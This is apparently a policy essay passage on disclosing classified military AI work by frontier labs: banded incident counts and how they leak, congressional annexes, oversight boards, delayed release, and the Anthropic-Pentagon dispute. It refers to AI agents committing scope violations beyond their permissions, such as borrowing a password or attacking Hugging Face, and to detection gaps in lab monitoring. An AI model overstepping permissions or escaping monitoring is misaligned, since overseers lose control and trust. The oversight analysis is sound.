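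The FBI's argument is persuasive for recent figures on particular kinds of order. It is harder to see from the public evidence why a total from 2013 would still have helped a terrorist in 2023. The classified evidence may explain this, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

An AI lab that sued to publish counts from a classified network would probably do worse than Twitter did. Twitter never asked for the government's demands, whereas a lab signs a contract and its staff sign secrecy agreements. The lab would have a stronger case for publishing counts of tests it ran on its own data. The court distinguished information people receive through a confidential government process from information they already had, and counts of such tests seem to be information the lab already had.

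### A specimen for an AI lab

Section 1874 covers only surveillance demands, but a lab could use the same method to report on classified work if the government agreed. Suppose it counted four things every six months:

- classified deployments, counting each model version on each network once
- complete runs of its safety tests on government versions
- scope violations, in which a model went beyond its task or permissions
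- safeguards that the lab weakened or removed because a customer asked

All the figures in this specimen are invented. The lab would keep the true counts secret and publish one of the last three columns.

| January–June 2027 (invented) | True count | Bands of 250 from zero | Bands of 10 from zero | Bands of 10, with zero separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified deployments | 6 | 0–249 | 0–9 | 1–9 |
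| Safety test runs | 34 | 0–249 | 30–39 | 30–39 |
| Scope violations | 16 | 0–249 | 10–19 | 10–19 |
| Safeguards changed at a customer's request | 0 | 0–249 | 0–9 | 0 |

The statute's bands of 250 are too wide for this purpose because every row falls in the same band. Bands of 10 are much better because they show that the lab tested its government versions and that at least ten violations occurred. But they still don't show whether the lab changed any safeguards.

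Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 40% chance the lab changed no safeguards, a 50% chance it changed one to nine, and a 10% chance it changed more. A report of 0–9 rules out only the last possibility. The chance of no changes rises to 40 / 90, or about 44%, so the reader has learned almost nothing about whether the lab changed any safeguards. If the lab could report zero separately, the reader would know.

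If labs report zero separately, however, any lab that prints 1–9 reveals that it has at least one item to count. This would be harmless for deployments the Pentagon has already announced, but it could expose a compartmented project if that was the lab's only classified work. The 2014 settlement addressed a similar problem by letting companies add a general note that their figures might or might not include orders subject to the longer delay. A lab could add a similar note about unacknowledged projects, but readers would then have to trust a count that might be incomplete.

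### Working out a hidden number

Bands can also reveal more than their publisher intends, because readers can compare them. In 2014 Yahoo reported receiving 0 to 999 national security letters affecting 1,000 to 1,999 accounts, according to Transcend's *Microsoft, Facebook, Google and Yahoo Release US Surveillance Requests*. Since the letters affected at least 1,000 accounts, Yahoo must have received at least one, even though the band for letters started at zero.

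Running totals reveal more with each report. Suppose the lab in the specimen also publishes the total number of scope violations since it began counting:

| Report (invented) | New violations | Running total | True running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 10–19 | 10–19 | 16 |
| December 2027 | 0–9 | 20–29 | 23 |
| June 2028 | 0–9 | 30–39 | 31 |

The total was at most 19 in June 2027 and at least 20 that December, so there must have been at least one new violation in between. The third report gives a total of at least 30 by June 2028, with at most nine new violations since December, so December's total was at least 21. There were therefore at least two new violations in the second half of 2027.

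The reader can also work backwards. If December's total was at least 21 and at most nine of those violations were new, the June 2027 total was at least 12. That leaves eight of the ten possible values for June, and each further report like these would rule out one more. The lab could prevent this by publishing only the new violations for each period.

Outside information can reveal an exact number even faster. If the Pentagon announces one new deployment and the lab's band moves from 0–9 to 10–19, a reader who knows that nothing else changed can tell that the count rose from nine to ten. Delaying the report makes such comparisons less useful to an enemy, but it also makes the report less useful to everyone else, because after a year the lab may have replaced the model that caused the violations.

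### Why AI incidents are harder to count

Legal demands suit reporting in numerical bands because they are easy to count. The government sends each one to the company as a document, and both sides can keep a record. Demands within a category are also fairly alike, so 200 letters normally mean about twice as much surveillance as 100.

AI incidents have no such natural unit. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, and a lab could count it as one scope violation or as hundreds. Labs would have to use the same counting rule before anyone could compare their bands.

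The count also depends on how many violations the lab detects. Suppose one lab's models commit 40 scope violations on classified networks, but the lab has little access to the logs and detects only 10% of them. It counts four and reports 0–9. Another lab's models commit 15 violations, and the lab detects 80% of them. It counts 12 and reports 10–19. The second lab has safer models and better monitoring, but its report looks worse, so a lab could make its own report look better by monitoring less.

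Publishing the share of classified traffic that the lab can monitor would help. If the first lab had to print "under a tenth" next to its count, readers would know not to be reassured by 0–9. The lab could also state how many of the violations its customer found, since a lab that learns of most of its failures from the customer probably isn't detecting many itself.

Differences in severity are harder to deal with. An agent that opens a file without authorization and an agent that injures someone would each add one to the total. The lab could divide its 16 violations into, say, 13 minor ones, two serious ones and one that caused an injury. If it reported each category in bands of 10 starting at zero, it would publish 10–19, 0–9 and 0–9, and readers couldn't tell whether anyone had been injured. For the gravest incidents, where a single case matters, the lab should give an exact number or at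 least state whether there were any.

The security argument against doing so is weaker here than in Twitter's case. A terrorist who learns that the FBI is watching one platform can move to another, but an enemy who learns that a Pentagon model caused an injury can't choose which model the Pentagon uses. The information might still help an enemy decide which lab's systems to attack. To reduce that risk, the Pentagon could publish one exact total of serious incidents for all its AI suppliers. The public would then learn whether such incidents were happening, but not which lab was responsible. Surveillance reporting already works this way. The law, as published on GovInfo, requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the exact number of national security letters each year, although each company may give only a band.

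The government probably wouldn't need a new law to let labs publish incident counts in bands. In 2014 the Director of National Intelligence declassified the internet companies' banded figures under the existing executive order, more than a year before Congress acted. A Pentagon official with the authority to declassify incident counts could do the same. However, the internet companies had a strong reason to press for publication, because they needed to reassure their customers. In classified AI work the customer is the government, so a lab that wants to publish counts would do best to ask for permission in the contract, before any incidents occur.

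## Other ways to disclose part of the record

Numerical bands, paired accident reports and described redactions let the public see a small part of a secret record. Four other arrangements could release more of it, or let someone outside the lab and the Pentagon read all of it.

| Arrangement | Who sees the full record | What the public receives | Who can compel disclosure | How it fails | What it needs |
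|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety report with a classified annex | Congressional committees and their cleared staff | The report without the annex | Congress, by statute | The important findings end up in the annex | A statute |
| Standing panel of cleared experts | The panel | The panel's unclassified reports | The panel, if a statute gives it a right to records | The president dismisses members, or agencies withhold clearances | A statute; a contract could create a weaker panel |
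| Release after a fixed delay | The agency and usually the lab, until the date arrives | Most of the record, late | A court, if a statute sets the date | Officials extend the delay, or the record comes out too late to matter | A statute or executive order for classified records; a contract for the rest |
| Published terms on permitted use | The agency and the lab | The limits on use, without operational details | A court, under the Freedom of Information Act, with wide exemptions | Unpublished clauses change the meaning | The lab's next contract |

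### A classified annex

Congress often asks agencies for reports in two parts, one that anyone can read and a classified annex for its committees. In a lab's safety report on military AI, the public part could state which tests the lab repeated on its government models and whether the results led to changes. The annex would hold the logs and name the commands involved.

The government already reports in roughly this way on software flaws. When an agency such as the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can tell the vendor so that the vendor can fix it, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Officials decide which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Keeping a flaw secret leaves everyone else who runs the program open to attack. The Washington Times (2017) gave the example of Microsoft flaws that the NSA had kept secret. They leaked, and attackers used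 them in WannaCry, which crippled computers in more than 150 countries. The Pentagon would face a similar choice if it found a fault in a military model that the commercial version shared.

In 2017 the White House promised annual figures on both the security flaws it kept and those it disclosed, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*. The statute Congress later passed, as printed on GovInfo, requires a classified annual report to the intelligence committees with an unclassified appendix, which need only give the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to have been patched.

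The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives the first number as 39 and the second as "unknown". Ten of the 39 were reconsiderations of cases from earlier years. The government had presumably decided to keep those ten flaws secret and then changed its mind, which gave the vendors a chance to fix them. These ten cases are the best public evidence that the process affects what agencies do.

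The number of flaws that agencies submitted for review remains secret, so nobody outside can work out how often they choose secrecy. The 39 flaws they disclosed could be nearly all of 40 submissions or fewer than one in ten of 400. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that some flaws never enter the review, and reports that the appendix became public when Senator Ron Wyden released it. Under the law, the appendix goes to the committees, and a document can be unclassified without being published. A law on AI reports should therefore require the agency to post the public part itself, and should list the facts that part must contain.

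House and Senate rules give the intelligence committees a way to release classified information in the public interest, but the committees have almost never used it. In 2018 the House committee voted to release a memo about the surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump agreed to the release, so the episode shows little about what would happen if a president objected.

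Several proposals for military AI would require reports of this kind. Under Senator Peter Welch's AWARE Act, the Pentagon would submit annual risk assessments. Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, call the bill a starting point. They also want agencies to publish unclassified summaries of their AI inventories and of each "high-impact" system, with links to purchasing records and an account of how the agency managed the risks.

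Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls the use of opaque AI by secretive agencies a "double black box". In 2023 she suggested that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which the president must approve in writing and report to the intelligence committees. This would inform Congress better than the public. Toh and Ayoub's summaries would tell the public more, but an agency that wrote its own summary could leave out its worst results. The two proposals would work better together, because a committee with the full file could tell when a summary was misleading.

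### A panel that lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is the nearest precedent for a standing panel of cleared outsiders. It has five seats and reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy. By law it can see agencies' classified records and ask the attorney general to subpoena private companies, but it can't declassify anything itself.

The board's most influential report, in January 2014, was on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Snowden had already revealed the programme, and the government was defending it as vital, a claim no outsider without a clearance could have checked. The board read the classified case files and reported that it had found no instance in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year, partly because of the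 report.

The board was also easy to disable. In January 2025 the White House told its three Democrats to resign or be fired, and left the one Republican, Beth Williams, in place. The fifth seat was empty. The Record reported that the board needs three members to start an inquiry or finalise recommendations. The term of its chair, one of the Democrats, was about to end, so even without the firings the board would have had only three members left, and dismissing any one of them would have stopped it from doing either.

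Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a district judge ruled in May 2025 that their dismissals were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order during the appeal. The case depends on whether Congress restricted the president's power to remove members. At a hearing in November 2026, their lawyer argued that Congress did so when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a clause from the board's statute (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

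Williams and the staff have kept working, and in April 2026 they issued a report on Section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. Agencies also collect some Americans' messages in the process. The staff concluded that the programme was valuable and that compliance had improved, but worried that the FBI was now searching the data for information about Americans too rarely. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the report "a BethCLOB report".

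The staff's conclusions may be right, but a board with one member can't produce a dissent. In 2014 the board had five members, and two of them disputed the majority's finding that the phone programme was illegal, so readers could weigh both arguments.

The board had also lost its quorum in 2017. According to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), members hurried to finish several classified reports beforehand, including one on the CIA. This preserved the work for officials with clearances, but the public could not read it at the time.

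An AI panel would need its own statute, since the board's remit is privacy and counterterrorism. The safest place for it would probably be inside Congress, like the GAO, where the president couldn't fire its members. The panel could investigate and report but couldn't order the Pentagon to do anything, and its members would still need clearances from the executive branch. In a more modest proposal from the Brennan Center, Toh and Ayoub want Congress to set up a commission, with members from civil society, to study the risks of mixing commercial and military uses of the same models. Such a commission could examine the general problem but would be a poor way to catch a failure next year.

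### An opponent in a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally hears only the government's side. Since 2015 its judges have had to appoint a cleared outside lawyer or expert when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find the appointment inappropriate.

In 2018 several outside lawyers argued that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data were too lax. The FBI wasn't keeping separate records of its searches for Americans or writing down its reasons for them. The court largely agreed with the lawyers, and an appeals court upheld part of the ruling. The FBI changed its rules, and the government published redacted versions of the opinions in October 2019. Because the FBI now records its searches for Americans separately, it can count them reliably and the public can follow the number. According to Nextgov, the number fell from more than 57,000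 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

The main limit is that the judge decides whether to hear from an outsider. No outsider took part when the court approved the surveillance of Carter Page in 2016 and 2017. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications. An outside lawyer might have asked better questions, but might also have missed facts that the FBI had left out of the file.

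A lab could borrow this idea without setting up a court. Its contract could name a cleared expert who must argue for publication whenever the Pentagon refuses to approve a safety report. The Pentagon would still decide, but it would first have to answer someone who had read the evidence and wanted it released. The contract should make the appointment automatic, so that an official who wants secrecy can't decide that no expert is needed.

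### Waiting a year, or twenty-five

Under Obama's classification order, an official who can't set an earlier date normally schedules information for declassification after ten years, or up to 25 if it is especially sensitive. Most records that reach 25 years become public automatically unless they fall under an exemption. These periods may suit war plans, but labs replace their models so often that a ten-year-old safety finding would be useful mainly for historical research.

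The process for software flaws has a much shorter timetable. Under the 2017 charter, officials must reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret after one year. The ten reconsidered flaws in the 2023 figures suggest that this review can change the decision, but the rule guarantees only the review, which may end in another year of secrecy.

A fixed release date can still be postponed. A 1992 law set October 2017 as the deadline for releasing the government's records on President Kennedy's assassination, unless the president certified that a release would do serious harm. Presidents Trump and Biden postponed the release of some records, and a large batch came out only in March 2025. An AI law with a similar exception should at least require the president to publish the number of records withheld and a new release date for each group.

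For AI incidents, it would make sense to disclose the model's behaviour separately from the operation. Suppose the agent in the earlier example borrowed the password in March 2027, and the lab fixed the fault that September. The lab could publish the behaviour and the repair in September 2028, a year after the fix, while the brigade's name stays secret for the usual ten years or more. If the delay ran only from the fix, a lab that never fixed the fault would never have to publish. The rule therefore needs a second deadline, such as two years after the incident, whether or not the fault has been fixed.

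A lab could accept such a timetable by contract for its own unclassified test results. For classified logs, an official would have to set the date when classifying them, which the existing order already allows. Neither the labs nor the bills described so far appear to propose a fixed delay for classified AI. The FRONTIER Act's deferral for confidential deployments has no end date.

### Publishing the limits on use

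Labs need less help from Congress to publish the terms on permitted use than to make other disclosures. OpenAI has published some of its terms, apparently with the Pentagon's consent, and the result suggests that publication can change a contract. The department accepted the clause on bought data after critics objected to the first excerpts. OpenAI said the two sides had added the wording to make its principles "as clear as possible". The critics may not have caused the change, but they could hardly have found the gap without the published text.

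The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that it chose the excerpts. A better clause in the next contract would commit both sides to publish:

- every permitted and forbidden use, with the definitions
- who decides whether a disputed use is allowed, and whether the lab can suspend service in the meantime
- whether later changes in law or policy loosen the limits
- any amendment to these terms, within 30 days
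- a statement, signed by both sides, that no unpublished clause weakens them

A few terms, such as permission to use the model against one named country, might reveal an operation. The parties could put those terms in a classified schedule, but they would then have to disclose in the signed statement that the schedule contains exceptions. Publishing the statement would give a committee or an inspector general specific limits to check and let employees know what their company had agreed to, though it wouldn't show whether the Pentagon obeyed the limits.

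The Pentagon might refuse. It has eight suppliers for its classified networks, so if only one lab insisted on publication, it could lose work to the others. Labs would have a better chance if they asked together.

### The Pentagon's working group

They may already have a place to do that. OpenAI wrote in its update of 2 March 2026 that the department planned a working group of leaders from the frontier labs, the cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI said it would take part and expected the group to be an important forum on emerging AI capabilities, privacy and national security. OpenAI didn't say whether the group would publish anything.

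Nothing public since then seems to show who belongs to the group, whether it has met or what it has discussed. The planned members are the customer and its suppliers, with no one representing the public or Congress.

The group might have a legal duty to be more open. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires a committee that gives an agency collective advice to file a charter, announce its meetings and make its records available, though it can close meetings on classified subjects. The act usually doesn't apply if members only exchange information or give individual views, and OpenAI's description of a forum for "ongoing dialogue" could fit that exception. The department could still publish the member list and an agenda, and any common contract wording the group produces would be worth publishing in full.

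## Does classified work weaken the labs' public accountability?

Even if the working group published everything it could, most of what happens on the classified networks would stay secret. The case that this damages the labs' claim to public trust has four steps:

1. Safety-focused labs ask the public to trust them with a dangerous technology partly because outsiders can check what they do.
2. Outsiders can't check classified work in the same way.
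3. For that part of a lab's work, the public therefore has to take the word of the lab and the government.
4. A lab in this position has a weaker claim to trust than it would have without the classified work.

It is mostly true that labs ask for trust on the grounds of transparency and outside scrutiny. All four main labs promised in Seoul to be open about how they test their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to embed outside evaluators. But the labs also cite other reasons to trust them, such as OpenAI's nonprofit control and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and none has ever offered to show outsiders everything.

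The claim that classified work escapes the usual checks has the best support. No outside evaluator seems to have examined a frontier model in classified use, and no system card seems to cover a government version. A defender of the labs could reply that ordinary customers' conversations are private too, and that METR can't read those at Anthropic either. But ordinary companies can complain in public when a model harms them, as Hugging Face did, which a military unit on a Secret network can't do.

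The third step is slightly too strong, because the public has also learned things from lawsuits, records requests and leaks. But these sources are irregular, and official assurances are a poor substitute for them. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". According to The Intercept, Snowden's documents showed a few months later that this was false. It took a leak to expose this false answer, though one case doesn't show that officials usually lie about secret programmes.

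People mostly disagree about the last step, which depends on whether someone else can check the lab's work on the public's behalf and how much secrecy about one part of that work should affect trust in the rest.

### Deeks's two theories

Ashley Deeks has written about both problems, and her two best-known ideas lead to different conclusions about AI companies.

Deeks argued in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) that companies can help check the executive branch when the public can't. Officials can use secrecy to hide illegal acts, bad policies or incompetence, and to avoid justifying their decisions. Congress, the courts and leakers act for the public in these cases, but imperfectly. Deeks added technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies, which she called "secrecy surrogates" and thought scholars had overlooked. These groups often know things the government doesn't, and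 the government needs their help. They can also challenge officials in private without revealing secrets.

Her examples come mostly from cybersecurity. In 2010 Google's engineers traced an attack on Gmail accounts to a computer in Taiwan, where they found evidence of attacks on at least 33 other companies. They alerted American intelligence officials and helped them establish that the attackers were in mainland China. Companies can also alert Congress, as well as argue with the agencies. In another of her examples, the chairman of the House intelligence committee first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns when a Microsoft representative mentioned them at a conference.

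Deeks thought companies had good reasons to play this role. Bad intelligence costs them money, and they fear damage to their reputations if people discover they helped the government break the law. She also listed reasons they might keep quiet: they could lose their access to intelligence, some of their staff used to work for the agencies, and their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

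She later described a "double black box", in which secretive agencies use opaque AI. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she explains how AI makes the existing secrecy problem worse. It is already hard to find out whether a secret operation was lawful or wise, and who was to blame if it went wrong. With AI, even the officials involved may not know why the system recommended what it did.

Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, asked whether a generally accurate AI system differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. It may not, but outsiders have no way to know whether the system is accurate, and an agency that can't follow the model's reasoning may not know either.

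A lab that supplies a classified model could either help or hinder oversight. It understands the model better than the customer does, so it could warn officials that they are relying on it too much. But it also built the opaque model, profits from its use and has trade secrets of its own. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center raises this objection in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). She quotes Deeks's concession that companies "exacerbate" the problem, since they could misstate how reliable their systems are or refuse to share data with the government. Patel thinks AI companies are unlikely to restrain agencies while they are urging those agencies to adopt AI and warning against regulation.

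Deeks has become less hopeful too. At the panel in September 2025, she said technology companies seemed to have lost interest in the ethics of their products since she began the book. But in a lecture the following spring, reported in Handrinos's *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (2026), she still included them among the actors who "sometimes have some leverage over the executive".

The two theories also imply opposite choices for a safety-focused lab. If companies make good surrogates, a careful lab should take classified work, because otherwise a less careful one will do it instead. But the lab may do more good by staying out and speaking freely if companies mainly add to the opacity.

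Deeks's argument also falls short of what the labs have promised. A surrogate checks the government in private, so if a lab persuaded the Pentagon to drop an unlawful use of its model, the public would be better protected but would know no more about the Pentagon or the lab. Deeks accepts that surrogates needn't be transparent themselves, but a lab that has promised to let outsiders check its conduct can't rely on that concession.

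### Anthropic as a surrogate

The Anthropic dispute is the best test so far of whether a lab can play this role. The military reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* relays a Semafor report that the trouble began when an Anthropic employee asked a senior Palantir executive about the platform's part in it. The Pentagon's leaders reportedly took offence. If this account is right, a supplier's private question was enough to put the relationship at risk, even though it is about the mildest check Deeks could have had in mind.

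*The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen 2026) calls the later designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk unprecedented for an American company. The designation made objecting much riskier even than before. Deeks had warned that surrogates can check the executive only while the executive needs them. The Pentagon needed Claude enough to keep using it for months after the designation, but it also signed up eight other suppliers. A lab that another supplier can replace has much less leverage than Google had in 2010, when Google held evidence the government lacked.

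It is also debatable whether Anthropic was doing what Deeks wanted surrogates to do. She was confident about companies challenging illegality and incompetence, but sceptical about them checking policy, because they have no democratic duty to the public. The Pentagon was asking for "all lawful uses", so Anthropic's two exceptions look like a policy check. But Toh and Ayoub argue that mass analysis of Americans' personal data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, and that automated killing without enough human oversight may violate the laws of war. If they are right, Anthropic was at least partly defending the law. In any case, it was declining to supply a product, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

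The dispute is mixed evidence about how much the public can learn about classified work. It made front-page news of contract limits that almost nobody had heard of, and OpenAI then published clauses it might otherwise have kept private. But the public had to rely on the parties' statements, court filings and leaks, and couldn't check the full contracts to see who was telling the truth. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and described Altman's public statements as "straight up lies". Readers had good reason to discount the accusation because Amodei runs a competitor that had just lost the work, but they had little evidence to refute it.

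The public also heard most from the supplier whose relationship with the Pentagon broke down. xAI has had no such dispute and has disclosed nothing about its terms. If limits become public only after a breakdown, the public will know least about the suppliers that get along best with the Pentagon.

### What employees wrote about secrecy

Employees at the labs have signed several open letters about military work, but only some are about secrecy. "We Will Not Be Divided", which hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed in February 2026, is about how the models are used. In the passage quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the signers asked their companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

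In a letter on 27 April, Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that its secrecy meant harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. One organiser said in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), "Classified workloads are by definition opaque."

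Google had proposed writing limits into the contract, but the organisers called them technically unenforceable, citing a Pentagon policy that bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. If the policy is as strict as they described, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it keeps full discretion over its safety software on the Pentagon's network. One of the two descriptions may be incomplete, or the Pentagon may have made an exception.

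The protest's signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who signed, said management had mainly encouraged workers to trust it to sign good contracts, and that "it's all left very broad". Much like the public, people who build the models therefore had only the company's word to go on.

The employees also made two smaller requests. According to Quartz (2026), they wanted Google to fully disclose its current defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board, with employees on it, to review future military deals. Disclosure would be useful even if it covered only unclassified terms. The ethics board would have the same problem as an uncleared safety committee.

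In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, a separate group of workers asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to tell staff about their contracts with immigration and border agencies. The request mostly concerns corporate confidentiality, which the companies could lift themselves.

Google reportedly signed its classified agreement within days of the April 2026 letter. In 2018, Google had let its Project Maven contract lapse after about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and at least 12 resigned. Deeks cited that episode as a sign that contractors were growing more willing to push back. Google's signing so soon after the 2026 letter is evidence against her view, although the company reportedly got some wording on surveillance and weapons into the deal.

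### Should elected governments do the checking?

One view is that Congress, the courts and inspectors general should supervise military AI, as they do fighter jets and spy satellites, because voters elect the government and not the labs. On this view, the public doesn't need to see everything. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) argues that Congress should set the limits, rather than the executive or companies. Altman has made a related point, saying it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

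This argument is persuasive about who should decide how the military uses AI, but the overseers often lack the facts. Patel, summarising Deeks's book, says Congress may not know which incidents to investigate, because members can't tell whether an AI tool wrote a key intelligence report or why an AI-powered weapon failed. Many members also see AI as essential to competition with China, so they may not want to scrutinise it closely. Patel adds that the reporting rules Deeks would borrow were designed for separate events, such as a covert operation, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day.

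The other checks are also weak at present. Courts can't act until somebody brings a case, and they defer to the executive on national security. Lederman said at the panel that under the Trump administration, intelligence staff must give the president the intelligence he wants "or be fired". The administration has also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and most of the privacy board.

This reply would cover only half the problem even if the overseers were better. An inspector general can establish that the Army used a model lawfully without checking whether the lab retested it as the lab's own framework requires. Congress can't fulfill that commitment for the lab, which made it to the public.

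### How much of the labs' work is secret?

Classified use may be a small part of what the labs do. Emil Michael told Bloomberg in March that the Pentagon would start rolling out Google's agents on unclassified systems "because that's where most of the users are". By this spring, the Pentagon had also committed very little money under OpenAI's best-known contract, relative to the company's size. If nearly all of a lab's work is open to the usual checks, it seems unfair to judge it by the rest.

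But no lab has published the share of its usage, revenue or staff time that goes to classified work, so the public has to take this on trust as well. The share could also grow quickly. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, although much of that would presumably pay for drones and other hardware.

The better objection is that a small share of use can carry a large share of the risk. A wrong answer about a target can kill people, while a million mediocre meeting summaries mostly waste time. The system card for a lab's commercial model is no less accurate because a version of that model also runs on a Secret network. The small share of classified use is a good reason to keep believing that card, but not to stop asking about the classified version.

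### Secret operations and public safety tests

The most promising reply is that the government can keep an operation secret and still disclose how safe the model is. A lab could publish the failure rate of a government version on invented tasks without revealing where the Army was moving its fuel. Patel cites a precedent from surveillance law, where Congress required the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release. The redacted versions have let the public judge whether agencies followed the rules. She infers that the government could release more about its use of AI than people usually assume.

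But a model's safety can't be fully separated from its use. Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its internal workings, so developers have to test it in conditions like the ones it will meet. The double black box does the most harm here, because in classified work those conditions are secret.

The reply still holds for much of the information that matters, such as whether a lab's safety results got worse in the government version. Secrecy law doesn't generally bar labs from disclosing such information, though a contract might. But the labs haven't published it so far, which weakens the reply in practice. Outsiders don't know whether the Pentagon refused permission or the labs never asked for it.

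### Three kinds of harm

Critics of classified work tend to run together three possible harms, and the evidence for each is very different.

The loss of information is well documented and includes the unpublished contracts and the missing system cards, but it mostly concerns new work. There is no good evidence that labs have begun to publish less about their commercial models because they also serve the Pentagon.

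Classified work could plausibly damage the credibility of what labs do publish, but the evidence is mainly statements by individuals. Brad Carson told The Intercept that he normally presumes people are telling the truth, but he said of OpenAI, after its shifting statements about its contract, "I don't really trust you on this one anymore". The Council on Foreign Relations published an argument that trust that the AI sector is free from government influence is "critical" to American leadership in AI. That article was about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but foreign customers could also worry about a lab that the Pentagon pays.

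People already had other reasons to distrust the labs. OpenAI's terms once banned the use of its technology for warfare, and the company deleted the ban without announcing it. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. Outsiders noticed both changes because the original promises were public. They would not notice if a lab and the Pentagon loosened a limit in an unpublished contract, which is a good reason to give such limits less weight.

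Researchers could measure the effect on credibility by showing survey respondents the same system card, telling a random half that the lab also runs an undisclosed version for the military, and asking both groups how much they believe the card. General polls about trust in AI companies wouldn't isolate this effect, because people also distrust these companies over jobs, privacy and much else. Without such a survey, it is hard to say how large the effect is, or even whether it is always negative. Some people may trust Anthropic more because it gave up classified work over its limits. The employees' letters can't settle the question either, since the signers chose to sign and are a small fraction of Google's staff.

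The third harm is that safety researchers may be drawn into work they can't discuss. The secrecy rules for cleared staff make this likely, but its scale is unknown. OpenAI hasn't said how many of its safety researchers work on the Pentagon deployment or how much time they spend on it. The Next Web reports that a third of those who signed the April letter at Google asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, but they were afraid of their employer, not of secrecy law.

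No safety researcher at a frontier lab seems to have said publicly that classification stopped them from publishing a result. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a researcher in that position might not be allowed to say so. The harm also comes with a benefit, since cleared safety staff probably make a deployment safer. A lab could make the harm easier to judge by publishing how many of its safety researchers hold clearances and roughly what share of their time goes to classified projects.
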